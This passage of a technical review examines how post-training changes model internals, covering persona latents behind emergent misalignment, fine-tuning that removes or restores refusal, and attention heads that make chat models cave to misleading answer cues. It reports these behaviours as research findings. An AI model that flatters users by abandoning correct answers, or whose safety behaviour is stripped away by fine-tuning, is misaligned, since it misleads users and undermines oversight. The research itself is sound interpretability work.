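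The rising and falling latents also differ in how they respond to steering. Steering the persona latents could push a model towards misalignment or away from it, depending on the sign. Strengthening an assistant latent could, in many cases, restore a misaligned model, but weakening these latents had little effect on the original model. OpenAI concludes that persona features drive misalignment and assistant features protect against it. Redundancy among the assistant latents would also explain this asymmetry. If ten latents each support the assistant's usual behaviour, strengthening one may be enough to restore that behaviour, while weakening one leaves the other nine in place.

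### Whether undoing alignment shows how it was installed

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hundred benign samples restored alignment in a misaligned model. Alignment is also known to be easy to remove. People often cite both findings as evidence that safety training affects only when existing features fire, not what they encode, reasoning that a change must be slight if so little data can reverse it.

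That inference is sound as far as erasure goes, because a behaviour that returns after brief training can't have been deleted from the network. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the toxic neurons in their trained model could still produce toxic text when they fired. Such results show what safety training left in place, but little about what it added.

In the earlier worked example, the refusal threshold was 2, and the score was 4 after the timing change, 3.2 after the gating change and 3 after the content change. Further training that lowers the score by 2.5 on every prompt leaves 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5. All three models now answer, and the harm feature in each fires exactly as it did before the further training. Neither the outcome nor the effort needed to reach it shows how the refusal arose. Zhao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since training that weakened refusal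 barely changed the harmfulness reading.

Restoring alignment also differs from training it into a model for the first time. Wang and colleagues' models had been through full post-training, and the harmful fine-tuning was brief. A few hundred samples may have been enough to restore alignment because the assistant features were intact but less active. A base model that had never developed such features might need far more samples.

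Still, how a model acquired a behaviour affects how easily it loses it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 135-million-parameter models on web text, and for some models they mixed in part of the data later used for post-training. After post-training on texts about music, models with and without this early exposure performed almost equally well on music. After further training on chemistry, the models with early exposure had forgotten less. A separate test on OLMo 2 7B compared supervised examples that the fine-tuned model predicted about equally well. Forgetting was about a quarter as large for examples that the base model had already predicted well as for unfamiliar ones.

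So if a model loses a behaviour easily, that is weak evidence that pretraining gave the behaviour little support. People usually argue the opposite, that easy removal is a sign that post-training merely reused what the model had learned in pretraining.

### A proof that absent features stay absent

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about what post-training can create. They replace the language model with a two-layer linear network, $\theta = W_1 W_2$, which learns three tasks one after another. Each task is to reproduce a matrix $A^t$, and all the matrices share the same input and output directions:

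$$A^t = U\,\Sigma_t\,V^\top$$

A feature is one input direction paired with one output direction, and its strength is the matching entry of the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_t$. Some features have the same strength in every task. Others have a different strength in each, so learning one task worsens performance on another. A third group is active only in the post-training task. Without early exposure, the pretraining data never vary along the input directions of these specialised features, and the network doesn't learn them.

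The theorem says that post-training can't add them afterwards. One feature is enough to see why. Let the network compute $y = a b x$, with one weight per layer, and let the right answer be $y = s x$. For inputs of unit variance the loss is $(ab - s)^2$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2b\,(ab - s), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2a\,(ab - s)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both gradients are zero, however wrong the answer is, because each layer gets a training signal only through the other. The network then has to reduce its post-training loss by distorting features that other tasks also use, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites the result. Early exposure avoids this by giving the specialised features a non-zero strength before post-training starts. Even a small share of post-training data can be enough if the features are strong in that data.

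Applied to safety, the theorem would rule out one form of the content hypothesis, but there are several reasons to doubt that it applies to real networks. An exact zero is a special case. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.001, with $s = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the product $ab$ gets halfway to its target in about 350 steps. A nearly absent feature can therefore still be learned, but with a delay, and the outcome depends on how small it is and how long post-training lasts. The weights of a trained transformer are rarely exactly zero, and its nonlinear neurons respond to mixtures of features, which presumably gives a new feature a nonzero starting point.

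The argument depends even more on the assumption of shared directions, which means that the input and output of a specialised feature are either both present or both missing. If the input side already exists, so $b = 1$, and only the output is new, so $a = 0$, then the first gradient is $-2s$ and the network starts to learn at once. Gradient descent can therefore connect an old signal to a new output direction even in this linear model. Jain and colleagues observed something much like that, and Reblitz-Richardson's account of refusal in Olmo 3 would also be compatible with the mathematics without this assumption.

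The theorem may also be irrelevant to refusal, because the relevant features probably exist before post-training. Llama and Qwen base models already refuse some harmful requests, and Olmo 3 was trained on instruction data before post-training. These models are closer to Feng and colleagues' case with early exposure than to their case without it. Feng and colleagues measured losses rather than features in their language-model experiments, and they didn't study preference training or reinforcement learning.

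### A constant bias from narrow data

All of these experiments use narrow data, and narrow data have a side effect that broad post-training seems to lack. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a single purpose. Some had learned false facts and some gave bad advice. Others played a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a fondness for cats. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens:

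$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right)$$

This average revealed the subject of the training, although it should contain nothing recognisable if fine-tuning affected only relevant inputs. With $\bar{\delta}$ added to its activations, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about high-growth stocks. A language model that received such outputs, and could send five prompts of its own, identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the outputs, it did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts.

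Minder and colleagues think the bias is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with the earlier model's value. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, differed so much from its earlier version that replacing almost any direction did some harm.

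A constant bias is a level shift, like the one Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude's emotion readings. It raises every latent whose reading direction overlaps with $\bar{\delta}$, on every prompt, even if the latent is unrelated to what the model learned. This may partly explain why persona features also rose after training on good medical advice. The 33 models include six with emergent misalignment, so the concern applies directly to the persona studies. OpenAI's ranking is less affected where it compares misaligned models with control models, because a bias common to both cancels. The offset that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 might be the same kind of bias.

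Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, and that training on a somewhat broader domain left a weaker one. Safety examples are only part of a developer's data, so a constant shift towards refusal would raise the loss on the rest. An experimenter who trains only on refusals has no other data on which the loss would rise, and so may find a level shift that a developer's safety training would not produce.

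Minder and colleagues reduced the bias by mixing pretraining text into the narrow data. One part of pretraining text to ten parts of fine-tuning data was enough to weaken the bias considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B it removed the bias. But that model also learned the intended false facts less well, and the other models showed a milder version of the same trade-off. Making such an experiment more like real post-training can therefore weaken the change that the experimenter wanted to study.

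## Swapping parts between models

Researchers can also test what causes a released model's behaviour without training a new one. They move part of the chat model into the base model, or the reverse, and run the hybrid. If the behaviour moves with the part, the change in that part is enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the cause may lie elsewhere or depend on changes in several parts.

What a swap carries over depends on what the researcher moves:

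| What moves | Changes to the part's own weights | Effects of changes in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| A head's weights | yes | no |
| A head's attention pattern | query and key weights only | yes |
| A head's output | yes | yes |
| The residual stream at one layer | – | yes, all of them |

Copying a head's weights from one model to the other can fail even if the head behaves differently in the two models, because the difference may come from the layers that feed it. For the same reason, successfully swapping the head's output doesn't show that the change began in that head.

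### Patching activations across models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which gives two models the same input and replaces an activation in one with the activation from the same place in the other. Ordinary patching uses one model and two inputs.

In the object-tracking task, a text states which object is in each of seven boxes, and the model completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama 7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in Llama that matched the whole model's accuracy with every other head's output replaced by its average. The same 72 heads reached 72% and 73% in the arithmetic models, while random sets of heads scored almost zero.

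Some of these heads locate the right object in the text, others pass that position along, and the rest use it to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues patched the outputs of an arithmetic model's fetching heads into Llama, Llama's accuracy rose to the arithmetic model's level. They conclude that fine-tuning improved a mechanism the base model already had.

The patch shows that the base model's later layers could already use the better signal, so the improvement didn't require a gating change above those heads. It is weaker evidence of where the improvement arose, because the fetching heads' outputs include the effects of every earlier change. A separate search in each arithmetic model found a circuit of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. The added heads had the same functions as the old ones, so the mechanism grew but still worked the same way.

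### A circuit for following misleading cues

The most detailed study of this type concerns sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as the user's statement "I think the answer is B." Other cues were a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example that gave the same question a wrong label. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the suggested option with it.

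The search for the responsible heads used patching within a single model, which meant resetting a head's output at the last prompt token to its value without the cue and checking whether the correct answer returned. In the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, resetting eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. In two models, heads were also chosen with one type of cue left out, and they still reversed 60% to 98% of the answers changed by that type. The cues therefore seem to share a circuit, though it is less compact in Qwen2.5 14B, where resetting eight heads reversed only 44% of the changed answers.

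The weight-copying tests used six of these heads or similar ones. After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu 3, an openly documented family of chat models built on Llama 3.1, gave the suggested answer on 80% of the test items. Replacing the query and output weights in the six heads with the base model's left the rate almost unchanged, at 81%. Copying the heads' key and value weights made no difference either.

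A positive control shows that copying weights can change the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model and tested it in chat format. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised how often the model gave the suggested answer from 21% to 57%, and copying the first twelve complete layers raised it to 90%. They also raised accuracy on questions without a cue from 3% to 22% and 72%, respectively. The early layers may therefore have learned to process the chat format in general, giving the heads in later layers inputs they could use.

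### The same comparison in plain text

Chat models seem to cave more than base models, which is odd if the heads exist before post-training. Gupta and colleagues trace most of this difference to the prompt format, a problem that Nakamura's template-controlled protocol addresses for activations. Four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of uncued questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The table gives caving rates on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without the cue.

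| Model | Chat format, base / chat model | Plain text, base / chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% / 62% | 70% / 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% / 37% | 71% / 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 48% | 75% / 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% / 77% | 33% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% / 15% | 51% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21% / 15% | 25% / 8% |

In chat format, post-training appears to create the behaviour in the first four models. In plain text, the increase reverses or disappears in three of them. It remains in OLMo 2, but isn't statistically significant when scored from the text the models write.

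Chat models normally run with their template, so comparing them with base models on plain text may understate how much they give in to cues in normal use. The comparison does show that most of the base models already followed cues readily, which is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training built the mechanism.

### Activating the heads with little or no training

Gupta and colleagues then asked how much training it takes to make a base model give in to a suggested answer in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. After 50 updates, it gave the suggested answer on 86% to 94% of the test items. Tulu 3's supervised checkpoint, trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. These rates are higher than on ordinary questions because the test items were ones on which Llama's official chat model gives in.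 On unselected questions, the small run raised the probability of the suggested option about as much as Tulu 3's supervised training did.

Resetting the eight heads found in the official chat model reversed 54% to 73% of the newly changed answers, so the small run had largely used the same circuit. Even 200 programming examples had a similar effect on behaviour, but a smaller share of the effect passed through these heads.

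Changing the prompt also partly activated the circuit, without any training. In the base model, putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the cue's effect on the suggested option's probability from 0.06 to 0.14. The effect was 0.04 when the same texts lacked user and assistant markers, and 0.47 in the full supervised model. The weights are identical in all three base-model conditions, so only the heads' inputs can explain the rise. This is unusually clear evidence that the same components can start to act in a new context without any change in what they compute, though the effect is much smaller than that of training.

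A single vector had a larger effect. The researchers averaged the difference between the supervised and base models' activations at layer 12, then added it to the base model's stream at the last prompt token. On items not used to compute the vector, the base model then gave the suggested answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the supervised model and about 18% for the base model with a random vector added. Adding a fixed vector is a level shift at that layer, and here it was enough to activate the cue-following heads above. But the steered model answered only 40% of uncued questions correctly, compared with 79% for the supervised model, so the vector reproduced the supervised model's caving much better than its ability to answer.

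### Attention patterns before and after reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints with the RL checkpoints trained from them, in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 at several sizes. The cue raised the wrong option's probability more after RL in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The increases were modest, from 0.009 to 0.116. The exception was Tulu 3 70B, where RL had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model.

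The attention swap described earlier exchanged patterns between these checkpoints in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Its six middle layers lie just below the lowest "reader", the researchers' name for a head that mostly attends to the letter of the suggested option. If $S$ is the cue's effect on the suggested option's probability, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{RL, swapped}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}$$

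when the RL model receives the DPO model's patterns. $M$ is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if it brings the RL model down to the DPO level. The table also gives the results of exchanging only the queries, only the keys, or only the values, which are what a head takes from the positions it attends to.

| What moves | Tulu 3 8B, into RL / into DPO | OLMo 2 7B, into RL / into DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
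| Queries only | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.54 |
| Keys only | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

Most of the difference thus depends on what the middle layers attend to. Changing this attention affects the base models too. When Gupta and colleagues scaled these layers' attention to the cue in the Llama base model, the cue's effect rose steadily, from 0.05 with no attention to 0.23 at four times the normal level. This supports the view that fine-tuning changes routing and strength, since the base model already responds to the cue in this way and training only has to increase the attention.

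The values fit this account less well. The researchers had predicted that swapping them would move less than 0.3 of the difference, but in Tulu it moved more. Some of what the heads read at the positions they attend to must therefore have changed too, in strength or in content. The two kinds of evidence also come from different stages of training, since the weight copies compare base models with fine-tuned ones and the attention swaps compare DPO with RL. Nobody has shown that the difference between DPO and RL lies outside the heads' weights, or that an attention swap would explain the larger change from base to supervised model.

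The researchers list 13 criteria that they set in advance and their tests missed, though their log of the rules has no external timestamps. One criterion required the six middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set. Tulu missed this criterion because random sets of layers that included layer 17 moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the middle layers. Layer 17 contains the most influential "writer", a head that strongly affects the answer but mostly attends to something other than the suggested letter. In a second round, the researchers excluded that layer and drew 20 new random sets for each model, and all 80 values were below 0.3. But they had noticed layer 17's role on the same questions, so this result is weaker confirmation than meeting the original criterion would have been.

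Resetting the circuit also has much less effect outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief, resetting it reversed 15.6% of changed answers in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best set of random heads. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit's heads may overlap with heads that select answer letters, which would explain why the effect is so large when the answer is a letter.

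### Late layers on top of another model's early layers

A swap of whole blocks of layers can test how much a change in later layers depends on changes in earlier ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, cuts a base model $B$ and its descendant $D$ at the same layer and runs all four combinations of lower and upper parts. Both models receive the same plain text, up to the first point where they prefer different next tokens. Let $Y(U, L)$ be the score of the descendant's token minus the score of the base model's token, with lower part $U$ and upper part $L$. Then

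$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

$\Delta_B$ is the effect of the new upper layers when they run on the base model's state, and $\Delta_D$ is their effect when they run on the descendant's own state. The difference $C$ is an interaction, which measures how much larger the effect is when the new lower layers produce the state.

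For a single feature with activation $a$ below the cut and effect $g$ above it, $Y$ is $ga$. Substituting the changes $\Delta a$ and $\Delta g$ gives

$$\Delta_B = a\,\Delta g, \qquad C = \Delta a\,\Delta g$$

So $C$ is the product term that appears when timing and gating change together. The earlier worked example, in which a harm feature leads to refusal, gives these values:

| What training did | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_D$ | $C$ |
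|---|---|---|---|
| Timing change only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gating change only | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Both, with $a$ and $g$ each going from 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New feature that only the new upper layers use | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Zhou applied the test to five pairs of base and chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, cut at about 60% of their depth. On average, the chat model's upper layers raised the score by 0.759 when given the base model's state and by 2.439 when given the chat model's own. The scores are logits, so these increases multiply the odds of the chat model's token over the base model's by about 2 and 11, respectively. In all five pairs, the upper layers had a larger effect on the chat model's own state.

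At this cut, a timing change alone would leave both effects at zero, and a gating change alone would make them equal, so neither can produce these numbers. About 31% of the upper layers' effect remains when they run on the base model's state, and this part looks like simple gating. The rest requires changed lower layers, which may activate old features more strongly or supply new features that the upper layers have learned to use. $C$ is positive in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

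A hybrid could also perform badly because its halves don't fit together, which would lower $\Delta_B$. To test whether a rotation of the whole stream was responsible, Zhou first aligned the two models' coordinates, and the interaction changed only from 1.609 to 1.615. OpenMath2, a mathematics model descended from Llama 3.1 8B, shows that a mismatch is not inevitable. On mathematics prompts, its upper layers raised the score by 3.430 on the base model's state and by 3.275 on its own state. A large change in late layers can therefore rely almost entirely on what the base model already supplies.

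On a common set of 1,400 prompts, the interaction was −0.54 for OpenMath2. For Tulu 3, it was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after RL. Each checkpoint first disagrees with the base model at different tokens, so the increases may not mean that preference training made the upper layers more dependent on changes below. Zhou warns against attributing the increases to the individual stages.

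In a controlled test, Zhou fine-tuned two copies of the same base model to give identical replies in four formats. One copy learned from ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other from invented codes. The interaction was larger with the codes in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.56 for Qwen3 4B and 4.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou suggests that the base model can already interpret a familiar instruction, but a new code needs new processing in earlier layers before the upper layers can respond.

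A chat template that a base model never learned resembles such a code, and a harmful request in ordinary words resembles the familiar instruction. By this analogy, safety training could reuse the base model's processing of the request while relying on new processing of the template tokens. This is a conjecture, because Zhou's codes selected output formats. Only 150 of the 600 prompts in the five-pair comparison were safety prompts, so those averages mostly describe other behaviour.

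### Recognising a topic and refusing to discuss it

Work on political censorship and refusal addresses a related question: how recognizing a sensitive topic leads a model to a particular response. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) distinguishes detection from routing. Detection means that a probe can read the topic from the model's activations, and routing is the learned process that links the topic to a response. Under this distinction, post-training would leave the representation of a subject such as the Tiananmen protests in place and change how the model uses it to respond.

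Four chat models responded differently to the same politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5 7B answered with propaganda framing 94% of the time, GLM-4 9B answered accurately 88% of the time, and Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions. Yet probes could identify sensitive questions in all four models.

Frank also shows that such probes can easily mislead. With 48 prompts and about 4,000 dimensions, a probe reached 100% accuracy on its training prompts even when Frank shuffled the labels. A better test is to train the probe on five political topics and apply it to a sixth. Probes on the four models scored 93.8% to 99% on this test, so the models do represent political sensitivity in a way that generalises across topics.

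This is good evidence that detection doesn't determine the response, but weak evidence about what post-training changed. Frank compares finished models from different developers, not base models with their chat versions. The models also had different pretraining data, so some could have learned the propaganda framing before post-training. Frank's clearest example of detection without routing is Yi 1.5 9B, which detected the topic but never refused in English. But Frank excluded Yi from the main results because of data quality, and Yi is also missing from the comparison on held-out topics.

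*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a later study, looks for the components that do the routing. It describes a "gate" head in the middle layers of three chat models and, in later layers, "amplifier" heads that strengthen the signal towards refusal. In Qwen3 8B, the gate sits just above the layers where the detection signal forms. It attends to the sensitive word in a political question and to punctuation in a matched harmless one. This resembles the gating case in the worked example, where an attention head carries a signal from "poison" to the end of the prompt.

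Frank tested these heads by swapping their activations between sensitive and harmless prompts within the same model. In Qwen3 8B, running the sensitive prompt with the gate's activation from the harmless one closed only 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts, measured by the probability the model assigned to the harmless prompt's answer. The figure was 3.4% in Phi-4-mini and 8.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The effects are reliable but small, and Frank describes the gate as a trigger that depends on many later components. No small set of heads appears to control this behaviour, whereas eight heads control cue-following in multiple choice, though the two studies measure different outcomes.

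*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar separation in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests are furthest apart at layer 9, but the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal is much larger in later layers. The cosine similarity between this change and the harm direction never exceeds 0.10. Something between these layers must convert the harm signal into the refusal signal, but measurements of the finished model can't show whether post-training created that link or strengthened an existing one. Swapping the gate's attention pattern between a base model and its chat version would test this more directly.

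### Pathways that only a hybrid uses

Even a successful swap can misrepresent how the original models work. Zhou notes that patching may activate normally dormant pathways, the same weakness that Kassem and colleagues' oven example showed in steering. If some of the base model's later neurons happen to respond to a direction that only safety training introduced, the hybrid may refuse, which would make new content look like an old feature.

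Zhou's procedure reproduced a model's normal output exactly when the model received its own state, and Gupta and colleagues found that uncued answers stayed correct when they swapped the middle layers' attention. These checks rule out a broken procedure or general damage to the model, but they don't show whether a pathway that works in the hybrid also works in the base model. Showing that would require finding natural inputs that activate the pathway in the base model.

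Another reason the results on cue-following may not carry over to refusal is that refusal of harmful requests has a weaker basis in pretraining. Pretraining text presumably gives a model many occasions to adopt an answer that someone has just suggested, and most of the base models already did so. Some base models also refuse some of the time, but Reblitz-Richardson describes the direction behind refusal in Olmo 3 as substantially a post-training construction. In addition, the RL stages that strengthened cue-following rewarded verifiably correct answers rather than safe ones. Testing whether refusal works the same way would require repeating the attention swaps and Zhou's four combinations on harmful requests, at the position where the reply begins, and including harmless requests in the same format.
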